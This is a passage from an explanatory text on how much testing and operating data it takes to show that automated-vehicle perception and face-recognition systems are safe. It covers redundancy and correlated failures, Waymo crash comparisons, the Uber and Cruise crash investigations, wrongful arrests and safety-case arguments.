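Programs fail less often as developers fix the faults they find, and Butler and Finelli extrapolated this improvement using data from six programs. One program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Progress slows because common faults show up first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once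 in 5,000 years of running.

They also give a Bayesian version of the argument. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for t₀ hours without failure should put the chance of another t hours without failure at t₀ / (t₀ + t). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%. Anyone who wants even odds of a billion failure-free hours has to watch a billion first, or start with very strong beliefs. A company's good record with earlier systems gives limited help. If all ten of its earlier systems met their targets, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will is 11/12, or 92%.

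### 275 million miles without a death

Automated cars have an easier target than aircraft because human drivers crash so often. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation asked how far an automated car would have to drive to show that it causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers do. In the United States in 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the 3/n rule, the car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) cites this figure from the study.

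The distance is much longer for a car that is only somewhat safer than people. For a car that is 20% safer, RAND puts it at about 5 billion miles. Over that distance we'd expect about 43 deaths, compared with 54 at the human rate, which is just enough of a difference to be statistically significant. Even then, a car that really was 20% safer would pass only about half the time, because chance would often add a few deaths.

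Injuries are over a hundred times as common as deaths on German roads, so testing a system's injury rate takes about a hundredth of the distance needed to test its death rate. Records from deployed fleets can therefore support claims about injuries long before they can support claims about deaths.

### Starting with a belief about the car

A Bayesian analysis can shorten the test by using what the developer already knew. But it normally requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody can justify so many. When the data contain few failures or none, the probabilities the analyst makes up can determine the result.

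In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence supports, instead of a full prior distribution. Many prior distributions fit those beliefs, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence after the test.

Zhao and colleagues start with two beliefs. The assessor has confidence θ that the car's death rate is no higher than an engineering goal, ε. The rate also can't be below a certain floor, since a tyre can burst on a perfectly driven car. After n miles without a death, the assessor's confidence that the death rate is no higher than p is at least

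θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

This is the view of a sceptic who thinks the car either barely meets its goal or is slightly worse than p. In Zhao and colleagues' example, the goal is a car 100 times safer than American drivers, and the claim is only that it's as safe as those drivers. The table shows how far the car has to drive without a death for 95% confidence in that claim. Zhao and colleagues calculated the figures for 10% and 90%, and the others follow from the formula.

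| Confidence before the test that the car meets its goal | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

The 69 million miles of driving only have to raise an assessor's confidence from 90% to 95%, which means roughly doubling the odds, from 9:1 to 19:1. An assessor who starts at 95% doesn't need to test the car. The method's main benefit is that it makes this dependence on prior belief explicit.

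Zhao and colleagues suggest that the 90% could come from simulation and from a simple safety subsystem that engineers can verify by conventional methods, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. They would also consider how many similarly verified systems later proved free of safety faults. This is hard to apply to perception, because a subsystem that stops the car must itself detect when to stop. The simple obstacle detector that Salay and Czarnecki proposed might qualify. Comparing a system with people on a few thousand images would not justify the 90%, because the goal in this example is one death in nine billion miles.

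The method also requires a lot of driving after a death. If the assessor starts at 90% and the car then kills one person, the car has to drive 3.9 billion miles in total to support a limit of 4.12 deaths per billion miles. A standard Bayesian analysis that starts with every rate equally likely would require 1.15 billion. The sceptic can now argue that a car that met its goal would have a death rate close to the floor, which Zhao and colleagues set at one death in 10¹⁵ miles, so a death almost certainly means that the car missed its goal. The floor is a guess, and raising it to one death in 10¹² miles would cut the required distance to about 2.2 billion miles.

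Changing the car or the place weakens the evidence too. After 69 million clean miles in one city, an assessor who is 99% sure that a second city is no more dangerous for the car still needs 19 million clean miles there. An assessor who is only 80% sure needs 170 million. The same figures apply to a new version of the software, which is a problem for developers who retrain a detector every few weeks.

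*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) extends the method to components that can make two kinds of error, misses and false alarms. Its example is a monitor that decides whether to override the car's planned movement. The distinction between the two kinds doesn't affect the result while the monitor makes no errors, but it can matter a great deal after one error.

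If the log records only that the monitor failed, the assessor can calculate how many more clean decisions would restore 95% confidence. But if it also records that the failure was a false alarm, and the assessor had set a floor only for the total error rate, no number of clean decisions is enough, because the sceptic could have believed all along that a good monitor never gives false alarms. With a separate floor for each kind of error, the monitor can regain the assessor's confidence. The infinite requirement comes more from what the sceptic may believe than from how any real monitor behaves. Even so, developers should record which kind of error occurred, because a vague log can make a system look safer than a detailed log of the same events would.

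### From kilometres to labelled frames

Test drives measure the whole car, whereas testing the perception component alone requires labelled images. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, estimated how many labelled frames it would take to show that a component is safer than people. They started from the 2019 death rate on German roads, which was 4.0 per billion kilometres.

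| Step | Low estimate | High estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance per fatal accident caused by a person | 250 million km | 2.5 billion km | Statistics; the high figure adds an ad hoc factor of 10 |
| Distance between labelled frames | 10 m | 1 m | Ad hoc |
| Factor for statistical confidence | 2.99 | 9.21 | 95% or 99.99% confidence |
| How much safer than people | 10 times | 100 times | Ad hoc |
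| Share of acceptable risk allotted to perception | 1/2 | 1/10 | Ad hoc |
| **Labelled frames** | **1.5 trillion** | **23,000 trillion** | |

The high estimate is about 15,000 times the low one. The choice of confidence level explains only a factor of three, and the remaining factor of 5,000 comes from assumptions that the paper itself calls ad hoc. The high estimate therefore isn't worth taking seriously as a forecast.

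The conclusion holds without most of those assumptions. If the component only had to match human performance, and perception errors could account for all the acceptable risk, the test would still need 75 billion frames. Labelling the 1.5 trillion frames in the low estimate, at five minutes a frame and the German minimum wage, would cost €1.16 trillion, about a third of Germany's GDP in 2019.

Frames ten metres apart are also clustered, so 1.5 trillion of them hold less information than the calculation assumes. But most would show nothing dangerous, and leaving those out would save a lot of work. Gottschalk and colleagues refuse to assume that anyone can reliably identify the harmless frames, because cars on autopilot have had fatal accidents in situations that people would consider harmless.

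Labelling errors would be at least as serious a problem as the cost. Suppose one label per million frames were wrong, a far lower rate than in any collection described earlier. A perfect component would still appear to fail 1.5 million times, and someone would have to check each apparent failure.

### Two components instead of one

Redundancy seems to reduce the amount of testing required. If a car has two components that can each detect a pedestrian, and it brakes when either does, it misses the pedestrian only when both fail. If each fails with probability p and the failures are independent, both fail with probability p², so each component's failure rate only has to be as low as the square root of the target. For a target of one failure in a hundred million, each component can fail once in ten thousand trials. Showing that rate takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, instead of 300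 million.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, published an influential version of this argument in 2017. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) explains the reasoning behind such designs. Carmakers traditionally merge camera, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a single picture of the road, so the sensors overlap but aren't independent. The alternative is to combine separate subsystems, for example one that can drive safely using only radar and lidar and another that doesn't depend on either. Mud on the camera lens or a metal plate that confuses the radar would then disable only one of them. If each subsystem fails with probability p, the paper gives the probability that both fail at once as p².

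Taken literally, p² gives implausible results. If each kilometre is a trial, two independent subsystems, each only as safe as a German driver, would together cause one death in about 80,000 years of all Germany's traffic. Either redundancy nearly eliminates road deaths, or the independence assumption is wrong.

Under Gottschalk and colleagues' low estimate, the target is one fatal perception failure in 5 billion km. With two independent components, each may fail once in about 70,000 km, and testing each for 261,000 km without a failure would be enough. This distance is slightly more than the 3/n rule gives, because both tests have to be right for the combined claim to hold. The total test distance falls from 15 billion km to 522,000 km, a factor of 28,712, and the number of labelled frames falls from 1.5 trillion to 52 million.

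But that factor depends on treating a kilometre as the trial. With a frame every 10 m, a kilometre contains 100 frames. If the frames are the independent trials, each component is allowed to fail on about one frame in 700,000, and the two tests together need only 5.2 million frames. The reduction factor is now about 287,000, ten times larger, although the car has not changed. The factor is larger because a joint failure now requires both components to fail on the same frame, whereas before, one could fail at the start of a kilometre and the other at the end.

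*Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* (Berk, Kroll and colleagues, 2017) uses an even shorter unit, a sensor cycle of a twentieth of a second. Its target is fewer than one dangerous perception error in ten million hours. Showing that a single sensor meets this target takes 19.2 million test hours without a dangerous error. With three independent sensors that decide by majority vote, each needs only 40 test hours, because the system can meet the target even if each sensor makes a dangerous error every 20 hours. If the unit were an hour instead of a cycle, the same method would require about 10,500 hours per sensor.

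None of these units is obviously right, and engineers could make the required test as short as they liked by choosing a shorter unit. A sensible unit would be about as long as a dangerous error lasts. Berk and colleagues note that an error in a single cycle rarely causes unsafe behaviour, since driver-assistance systems react only to information that persists over several cycles. They therefore suggest counting runs of consecutive errors for each sensor. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* raises a similar question about whether a sensor that misses an object in one frame out of 60 has failed at all.

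Braking when either component detects a pedestrian also increases false alarms, nearly doubling them compared with one component if the two components' false alarms rarely coincide. Borg and colleagues rated needless braking as potentially fatal in their simulated car, so the added false alarms could offset some of the safety gained from fewer misses. A majority vote among three sensors reduces both misses and false alarms, but only if the sensors rarely make the same mistake.

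### When failures coincide

The correlation r between two components' failures is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always fail together. For two components that each fail rarely and equally often, the joint failure rate is approximately

r × p + p²

As Berk and colleagues explain, r is then roughly the probability that one component fails when the other has failed. The table uses two components that each fail once in 100,000 trials.

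| Correlation | Both fail |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 0.0001 | 1 in 910 million |
| 0.01 | 1 in 10 million |
| 0.25 | 1 in 400,000 |
| 0.6 | 1 in 170,000 |

At a correlation of 0.01, which most researchers would regard as no correlation, joint failures are a thousand times as common as under independence. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that this would raise the number of test frames needed from 52 million to 36.9 billion. At a correlation of 0.6, adding the second component cuts the failure rate by less than half.

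Littlewood and Strigini explain that components' failures can be correlated even if nothing connects the components, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose one scene in 1,000 is hard, perhaps because a pedestrian is half hidden in the rain. Each component fails on 1% of hard scenes and never on the rest, so its overall failure rate is one in 100,000. Within the hard scenes the two fail independently, so both fail on one hard scene in 10,000. Overall, both fail on one scene in ten million, as in the table's row for 0.01. Using different teams, suppliers and training data wouldn't remove this correlation, because it comes from the difficulty of the scenes.

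In the best-known experiment on whether versions of a program fail independently, which Butler and Finelli describe, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of the same program on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, and they failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Butler and Finelli also show that a test can easily miss the problem. Suppose each of several versions fails about once in 100,000 hours. If the versions failed independently, two would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If two actually fail together once in 10 million hours, joint failures are a thousand times as frequent as the system's designers think, yet a test lasting 100 years would probably not contain one.

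### Networks that make the same mistakes

Gottschalk and colleagues measured the correlation between pairs of small neural networks on two standard collections of tiny images, EMNIST (handwritten letters) and CIFAR10 (animals and machines). They varied whether the networks in a pair had the same training data, design and method of setting the starting weights.

| | EMNIST | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|
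| Correlation with the same training data | 0.71 | 0.73–0.74 |
| Correlation with different training data | 0.57–0.58 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Average accuracy with the same data | 91% | 72% |
| Average accuracy with different data | 90% | 66% |

Changing the design or the starting weights made almost no difference. Different training data helped a little, but the networks also became less accurate.

They then trained pairs of networks with a penalty for making the same mistakes. A mild penalty on EMNIST lowered the correlation to about 0.5 and raised the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point. It is easy to make networks fail on different images if they're allowed to fail on more images overall. A very strong penalty pushed the correlation below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from over 91% to about 72%.

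Different views worked better in another experiment, in which five networks each saw a three-dimensional digit from a different angle, as a crude stand-in for different sensors. The average correlation was about 0.25. At least one of the five was right on 97% of the digits, although the individual networks were right on only 70% to 82%. That correlation would still reduce the test data needed by a factor of only about four, before allowing for separate tests of each component.

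Gottschalk and colleagues acknowledge that these are toy networks. They had two or three convolutional layers, took images at most 32 pixels wide, and misclassified roughly 10% to 35% of them in the paired experiments. A component fit for a car would have to fail thousands of times less often, and its remaining failures might be either more or less correlated. Some of the measured correlation may also come from wrong labels. If both networks read a letter correctly but the label is wrong, the scorer records a joint failure that never happened.

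The experiments show that separate training isn't enough to make networks independent, but we can't use them to estimate the correlation between a camera and a radar, which depend on different physics. Berk and colleagues don't supply that figure either, because their case study is synthetic. With a correlation of even 0.00001, their three-sensor system makes about seven million times as many errors as it would with independent sensors.

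Real sensors can fail together. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a classification of sensor faults, treats independence as a reasonable assumption for some isolated conditions, such as sunlight that blinds a camera but not a radar. The assumption is much less reasonable for faults that arise before the car's software combines the sensor data. Frozen or delayed frames can corrupt the combined data, and a calibration error can shift objects to the wrong place while every sensor still appears to be working. Berk and colleagues also mention heavy rain, a more ordinary shared cause, and objects that reflect little light.

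### Proving that failures rarely coincide

A developer who wants to rely on redundancy therefore has to show that the correlation is low. For two components, it must be about as small as p, or the r × p term will dominate the joint failure rate. Gottschalk and colleagues found that showing the correlation is this low takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly, even if the true correlation is zero. Butler and Finelli had reached the same conclusion about redundant software in 1993.

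For example, under the low estimate for German roads, each component is allowed to fail once in about 70,000 km, so the correlation also has to be about 1 in 70,000. By the 3/n rule, the developer would have to collect about 212,000 failures of the first component and find that the second worked every time. At one failure per 70,000 km, that would take 15 billion km of driving, the same distance that redundancy was supposed to make unnecessary.

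It is more practical to show only that the correlation is below 0.01, which takes about 300 failures of the first component during which the second never fails. Collecting that many would still take 21 million km of ordinary driving, but engineers can cause failures on purpose. They can smear mud on the lens, point the camera at a low sun or park a dark, unreflective object in the rain, and check whether the other component still detects the pedestrian. Three hundred staged failures are well within a carmaker's budget. The result would apply only to the causes the engineers thought of, in the proportions they chose. A cause they missed, such as a calibration error, could still make both components fail.

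## Records from vehicles and face recognition in use

Cars and face-recognition systems in daily use encounter failures that engineers did not think to stage in tests. Their operating records cover real weather, traffic and people in the proportions in which they occur, and list injuries rather than misplaced bounding boxes. But the records rarely isolate the perception component, because an entry usually starts with a crash or an arrest, and both require more than a perception error.

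The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a crash report from July 2026. A robotaxi in Miami Beach had stopped for a car that was pulling out. The car made a U-turn and hit a cyclist, whose bicycle flew into the front of the robotaxi. The report describes everyone's movements but not whether or when the robotaxi detected the cyclist, so it can't be used to tell whether the robotaxi missed the cyclist. Crash databases also leave out detection errors that don't lead to a crash, such as missing a pedestrian who then steps back onto the pavement.

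### Waymo's 271 million miles

By June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The method comes from peer-reviewed papers by its own staff, the latest of which covered 56.7 million miles.

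| Crashes involving | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| An airbag deployment | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An injury, at an intersection | 15 | 404 | 96% | 94–98% |
| An injury, one vehicle hitting another from behind | 88 | 169 | 48% | 36–58% |
| An injury, with a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 85–97% |
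| An injury, with a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74–94% |

The counts in the first three rows follow from Waymo's published rates and reductions. The intervals use the exact Poisson method, which suits counts of rare events, and treat the human rate as known.

The count of three serious crashes could still rise, because Waymo uses police reports to classify these crashes and marks the severity as unknown if it can't get a report in time. Three more serious crashes would lower the reduction from 95% to 90%.

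Waymo's advantage is smallest in rear-end crashes, probably because the other driver usually causes them. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* covers 78 crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Better perception can't do much to prevent these crashes, though perception errors can contribute to them. One Waymo stopped because it had detected a "potential nearby emergency vehicle" that may not have existed, and the car behind ran into it.

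### How the human rate is adjusted

Waymo estimates the human crash rate from police-reported crashes and total mileage in the counties where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road in the comparison, which excludes freeways. It weights each part of a city by how much Waymo's cars drive there, because dense districts have more crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo multiplies the human rate for these crashes by 1/(1 − 0.32), or 1.47. It makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably favours the human drivers.

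The comparison counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. When two human drivers collide, both vehicles count, just as a Waymo counts whenever it is in a crash. American drivers have 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, which involve 3.3 vehicles. Comparing a fleet's crashed vehicles per million miles with the human crash rate would make the fleet look about 70% worse than it is.

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) addressed under-reporting by filtering the crashes of automated cars instead of raising the human rate. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. They read descriptions of 736 crashes involving automated cars and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. They answered yes or maybe for 22%. These included 64 crashes of driverless Waymos in about 50 million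 miles up to the end of 2024, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The ratio is 0.32, with an interval of 0.25 to 0.40.

Both analyses put Waymo well ahead, but they use very different human rates. The table gives injury crashes per million miles.

| | Human rate (Teoh and colleagues) | Human rate (Waymo) | Waymo's cars to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.95 | 0.56 |
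| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.49 | 0.86 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 3.25 | 0.52 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 6.71 | 0.67 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the gap between the two human rates is about the size of the under-reporting correction. In San Francisco, Waymo's human rate is more than five times that of Teoh and colleagues, and the correction explains only a small part of the difference. Most of the rest is probably due to geography, because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urbanised area, while Waymo gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars drive most.

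Waymo's reduction in San Francisco is 90% against its own human rate and 47% against the lower one. Across all four cities, using the lower rates cuts the reduction from 82% to about 53%. This comparison is harsh on Waymo because the lower rates leave out unreported injuries, while Waymo's count includes minor ones that most drivers would never report. The lower rates also come from earlier years. Waymo still does better than human drivers in this comparison, but the size of its lead is far less certain than an interval of 79% to 85% suggests.

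Neither analysis adjusts for time of day, because nobody has suitable figures for when people drive. Crash rates are higher late at night, so a fleet that does a lot of night driving would look worse than it should.

Fifty million miles was too little to estimate crash ratios precisely for pedestrians and cyclists, who depend most on a car's detector. Teoh and colleagues counted one pedestrian crash, for a ratio of 0.24 (interval 0.03 to 1.69), and three cyclist crashes, for a ratio of 1.19 (interval 0.38 to 3.69). The longer record is much more informative, but only Waymo has analysed it.

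### Comparing crashes without mileage

Most other operators publish little or no mileage data, so nobody can calculate their crash rates. Tesla redacts almost everything in its federal crash reports, including the descriptions of what happened, according to Understanding AI. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, works without mileage by comparing the share of each crash type within each group's crashes. This method covers every company that files federal reports, but it can't show whether any company's vehicles crash more often than human drivers.

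The share of crashes that involved only one vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on the definitions used. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them. A detector that often missed stopped vehicles would cause more crashes in which the driverless car hits the vehicle ahead.

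Jang also found serious flaws in the federal data. Operators write their own crash descriptions. In 26 crashes, the recorded contact points showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but a language model used to classify the descriptions identified it as the striking vehicle in only seven. Among reports that listed a police agency elsewhere on the form, 46% had a description that never mentioned the police and made the crash seem too minor to report. Teoh and colleagues relied on these descriptions, so they may have wrongly excluded some Waymo crashes from their count.

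### Empty cars, remote staff and new software

Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, collects objections from independent researchers. Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University notes that around half of Waymo's mileage in California is driven with no passengers, so there is nobody inside to injure. Of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, 31 involved an empty Waymo, and Jang estimates that occupancy accounts for about 42% of the apparent difference in how often crashes cause injury. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and airbag crashes are down by the same 82%, which is good evidence against the claim that empty cars explain the whole result.

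Missy Cummings of George Mason University objects that nobody outside Waymo knows how often remote staff help its cars. If a car requests a person's help to identify an object and then drives on safely, the absence of a crash still counts as evidence for the software's perception. Waymo cites an outside audit that found its remote assistance follows industry practice, but an audit of procedures doesn't give the number of interventions.

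The record also combines many versions of the software. Koopman suggests that companies should "reset the odometer" after a major update. Waymo could rebuild its record for common crashes quickly, because it was driving almost 15 million miles a month by late 2025. Based on its own figures, human drivers would have about 57 injury crashes over that distance, and its cars would have about ten. If an update made the cars as dangerous as human drivers, a month of data would be enough to reveal it.

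A fault in one rare situation could go unnoticed for much longer. In December 2025, Waymo issued a recall because its cars were driving past stopped school buses. Passing a bus illegally usually injures nobody, so even a serious fault of this kind might not affect the crash rate. Cummings suggested that a bad software update was responsible, but Waymo declined to address this when Zipper asked. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the cars failed to recognise the buses' signals or recognised them and drove on. Hawkins (2026) notes in *The 5 Most Concerning Incidents Involving Waymo Vehicles* that some of the company's problems have persisted after a software fix.

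Henry Liu of the University of Michigan objects that Waymo decides what to share, and that its cars have mostly driven on streets with speed limits of 35 mph or less. Waymo publishes its crash list and mileage by location, so outsiders can check its calculations but not what the cars detected. IIHS's president says in the institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the current reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

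### Too few miles for a claim about deaths

Waymo's mileage doesn't yet support a claim that its cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. Waymo agrees, and doesn't report deaths separately. Its total is close to the 275 million miles that RAND's calculation requires, but RAND's figure assumes no deaths in those miles. Zipper counts two fatal crashes in Waymo's first 127 million miles.

The Waymo played little part in either crash beyond being hit by another vehicle. *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026) describes a January 2025 crash in San Francisco in which a Tesla travelling at 98 mph ran into a line of cars at a red light. The crash killed someone in one of the cars, and that car then bumped an empty Waymo. In the other crash, according to Understanding AI, a motorcycle hit a Waymo from behind as the Waymo was entering a parking lot. The impact threw the rider in front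 of another car.

Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, divides Waymo's 127 million miles by its two involvements in fatal crashes and gets a death rate higher than that of American drivers, who travel about 80 million miles per death. But this compares a fleet's crash involvements with deaths among all drivers, and several vehicles may be involved in one death. Teoh and colleagues count 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles of human driving, or one per 45 million. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about 2.8 fatal crashes over 127 million miles, so Waymo's rate is slightly lower.

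By June 2026, the expected human figure had risen to about six. Waymo had probably had two or three, since its serious and fatal crashes total three. The 95% interval is 0.2 to 7.2 for two crashes and 0.6 to 8.8 for three. Both intervals include six, so the difference could be due to chance. Koopman estimates that a clear comparison will take around 2 billion miles.

A report from Hunter College and the campaign group Open Plans, based on the same small numbers, put Waymo's rate of serious or fatal crashes at 1.5 times that of New York's ride-hail drivers. Miller rejects the finding and notes that the San Francisco crash accounts for a third of the evidence for it. If the evidence consists of three crashes, the interval for the ratio runs from about 0.3 to 4.4, even if the New York rate is exact.

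The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* answers Zipper with a serious-injury rate about a tenth of the human one. The two articles disagree less than their titles suggest, because The Argument's relies mainly on injuries and Zipper's gives more weight to deaths. Counting deaths will remain a poor way to judge a detector, because a count of fatal crashes can include a Waymo whose detector worked perfectly. In August 2026, for example, a car in Dallas hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

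### What investigators found in Tempe and San Francisco

Crash investigators can obtain a car's internal logs, so they can sometimes determine exactly what its perception component did. They investigate only a few crashes, usually the worst, so their reports can't be used to estimate rates, but they are very useful for designing tests.

In March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and switched between the two several times. At 2.6 seconds it classified her as a bicycle, then changed the classification twice more. With each change it discarded her earlier positions, so it repeatedly failed to detect that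 she was moving into the car's path. It also had no provision for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

The software detected that a collision was coming 1.2 seconds before impact. It then waited one second before acting, a delay Uber had built in to prevent braking for false alarms. The car hit her at 39 mph. At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car had been about 50 m away from her and travelling at 44 mph, a speed from which hard braking can stop a car in less than 30 m.

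For the last five seconds before the crash, this system would have scored well on a test that used one image at a time and accepted any detected obstacle. A useful test would have used whole sequences, including some of people crossing in the middle of a block, and measured how stable the system's labels were and how well it predicted each person's path. A safety argument that relied on human backup would also have failed, because the safety driver was looking at a phone, which the NTSB named as the probable cause.

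In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked hard but hit her, and she ended up underneath it. It then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over to the side of the road. An engineering review commissioned by Cruise found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and was programmed to pull over after one. One camera still showed her feet and lower legs, but the software didn't track them as part of a person.

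Ordinary pedestrian test sets show people standing or walking near the car, not lying under it. A human driver who has just seen a person fall in front of the car knows where that person must be, but a test on still images removes this advantage. The case also shows the danger of leaving a company in control of the evidence. Zipper reports that California regulators fined Cruise after concluding that the company had been less than truthful about what happened.

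A car sometimes should move after a collision, so a rule against ever moving wouldn't solve the problem. Understanding AI reported that in November 2025, a teenager in Scottsdale got out of a moving Waymo, which ran over his foot and stayed on it for more than eight minutes. Tests of what a car does after a collision need to include both cases where it should stay still and cases where it should move.

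### Chains, gates and blinded cameras

In May 2025, Waymo recalled the software in 1,212 cars after low-speed collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. Nobody was hurt, but NHTSA had noted that a competent driver would be expected to avoid some of these objects. A chain across a driveway is easy for a person to see, but it fills few pixels and reflects few laser pulses, and a test set made up mostly of cars and pedestrians may contain no chains.

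In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a camera-based system that a driver has to supervise, after crashes in poor visibility caused by conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. In March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a step that can lead to a recall. One concern is that the software did not detect that its camera images had deteriorated until just before a crash. A test for this has to check both whether the system finds the pedestrian in fog and whether it detects that its cameras are no longer reliable. SMIRK's anomaly detector was meant for the second task.

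### From a face match to a wrongful arrest

An accurate face matcher can still produce mostly false matches if police search a large enough database. Suppose a matcher wrongly declares a match for one in a million pairs of different people, and police compare a suspect's photograph with ten million faces. They should expect about ten false matches. The table assumes that the suspect is in the database and that the matcher finds them.

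| Faces in the database | Expected false matches | Share of all matches that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 91% |
| 1 million | 1 | 50% |
| 10 million | 10 | 9% |
| 100 million | 100 | 1% |

If the suspect isn't in the database, every match is wrong. Raising the threshold would reduce the false matches, but a blurred surveillance image may then produce no match even if the suspect is in the database. NIST's tests found that the false match rate also varies between groups of people, so the expected number of false matches can be far above ten for some suspects.

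A face recognition search returns people who resemble the suspect, so if a witness then picks one of them from a set of photographs, that adds much less evidence than it seems to. Police have wrongly arrested several people this way.

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. A face-recognition search using a poor-quality surveillance image had returned his driver's licence photograph. Police showed it with other photographs to a security contractor, who had seen the theft only on video and who picked Williams. He spent about 30 hours in custody. A 2024 settlement bars Detroit police from arresting someone based only on a face-recognition result, or on a photo line-up that follows directly from one.

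In 2023, the same police force arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking after a search matched a woman in a video to an eight-year-old mugshot of her. The victim also picked her photograph. Woodruff was eight months pregnant, and the woman in the video did not look pregnant. In 2025, New York police arrested Trevis Williams, who was about eight inches taller than the man the victim had described. In both cases, police could have ruled out the match from facts they already had, without comparing faces.

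These failures show why the whole procedure needs testing. Testers would give investigators poor images and the lists of lookalikes that a real search returns, leaving the culprit off the list in many trials. They would then count how often the procedure led to an innocent person's arrest. Testers can't predict that number by measuring the matcher and the human reviewer separately on balanced sets of pairs.

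Known wrongful arrests are not enough to calculate the error rate of face recognition in police use. *The Washington Post* had counted at least eight such arrests in the United States by January 2025, but these cases usually come to light only when the person can prove their innocence and finds a lawyer or a reporter. Someone who pleads guilty to avoid a trial may never be counted. Police forces also rarely publish how many searches they run, so nobody knows whether the known cases came from thousands of searches or millions.

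## From recognition accuracy to a safety argument

Crash and arrest records accumulate only after a system is in use, but a carmaker has to argue that its car is safe before selling it. It makes this argument in a safety case, which connects a hazard on the road to evidence about the car's parts. The detector's error rate is part of that evidence, several steps below the hazard in the argument.

### From a hazard to a requirement on the detector

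The table follows one hazard through a safety case, using invented numbers.

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The car hits a pedestrian because it brakes too late or not at all |
| Tolerable rate | Once in 100 million km |
| Share allotted to perception | One tenth, or once in a billion km |
| Exposure | A pedestrian steps into the car's path once in 10,000 km |
| Requirement on the detector | It fails in at most one such encounter in 100,000 |
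| Evidence | Staged, simulated and recorded encounters |
| Remaining doubt | Whether those encounters resemble future ones |

The requirement depends on judgements about the car, the roads and what society will accept. In a city where pedestrians step out once every 1,000 km, the same detector would have to be ten times as reliable. By the 3/n rule, the developer needs 300,000 encounters without a failure to show that the detector meets the original requirement. Collecting them in ordinary driving would take 3 billion km, so most of the evidence has to come from tests.

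Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, write the requirement as a contract. The contract states assumptions about the input, for example that street furniture may hide part of a pedestrian. It also states guarantees that the detector must meet when the assumptions hold, such as a limit on misses per frame. The developer then claims that

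P(guarantees hold | assumptions hold) > required level

Nobody can measure this probability over every possible input. Developers measure a score on a sample instead, and infer that if the score is above some target, the probability is above the required level. Burton and colleagues list six claims that a developer has to defend:

- The assumptions about the operating conditions and the rest of the car are valid.
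- A detector that meets its guarantees is good enough for the whole car to be safe.
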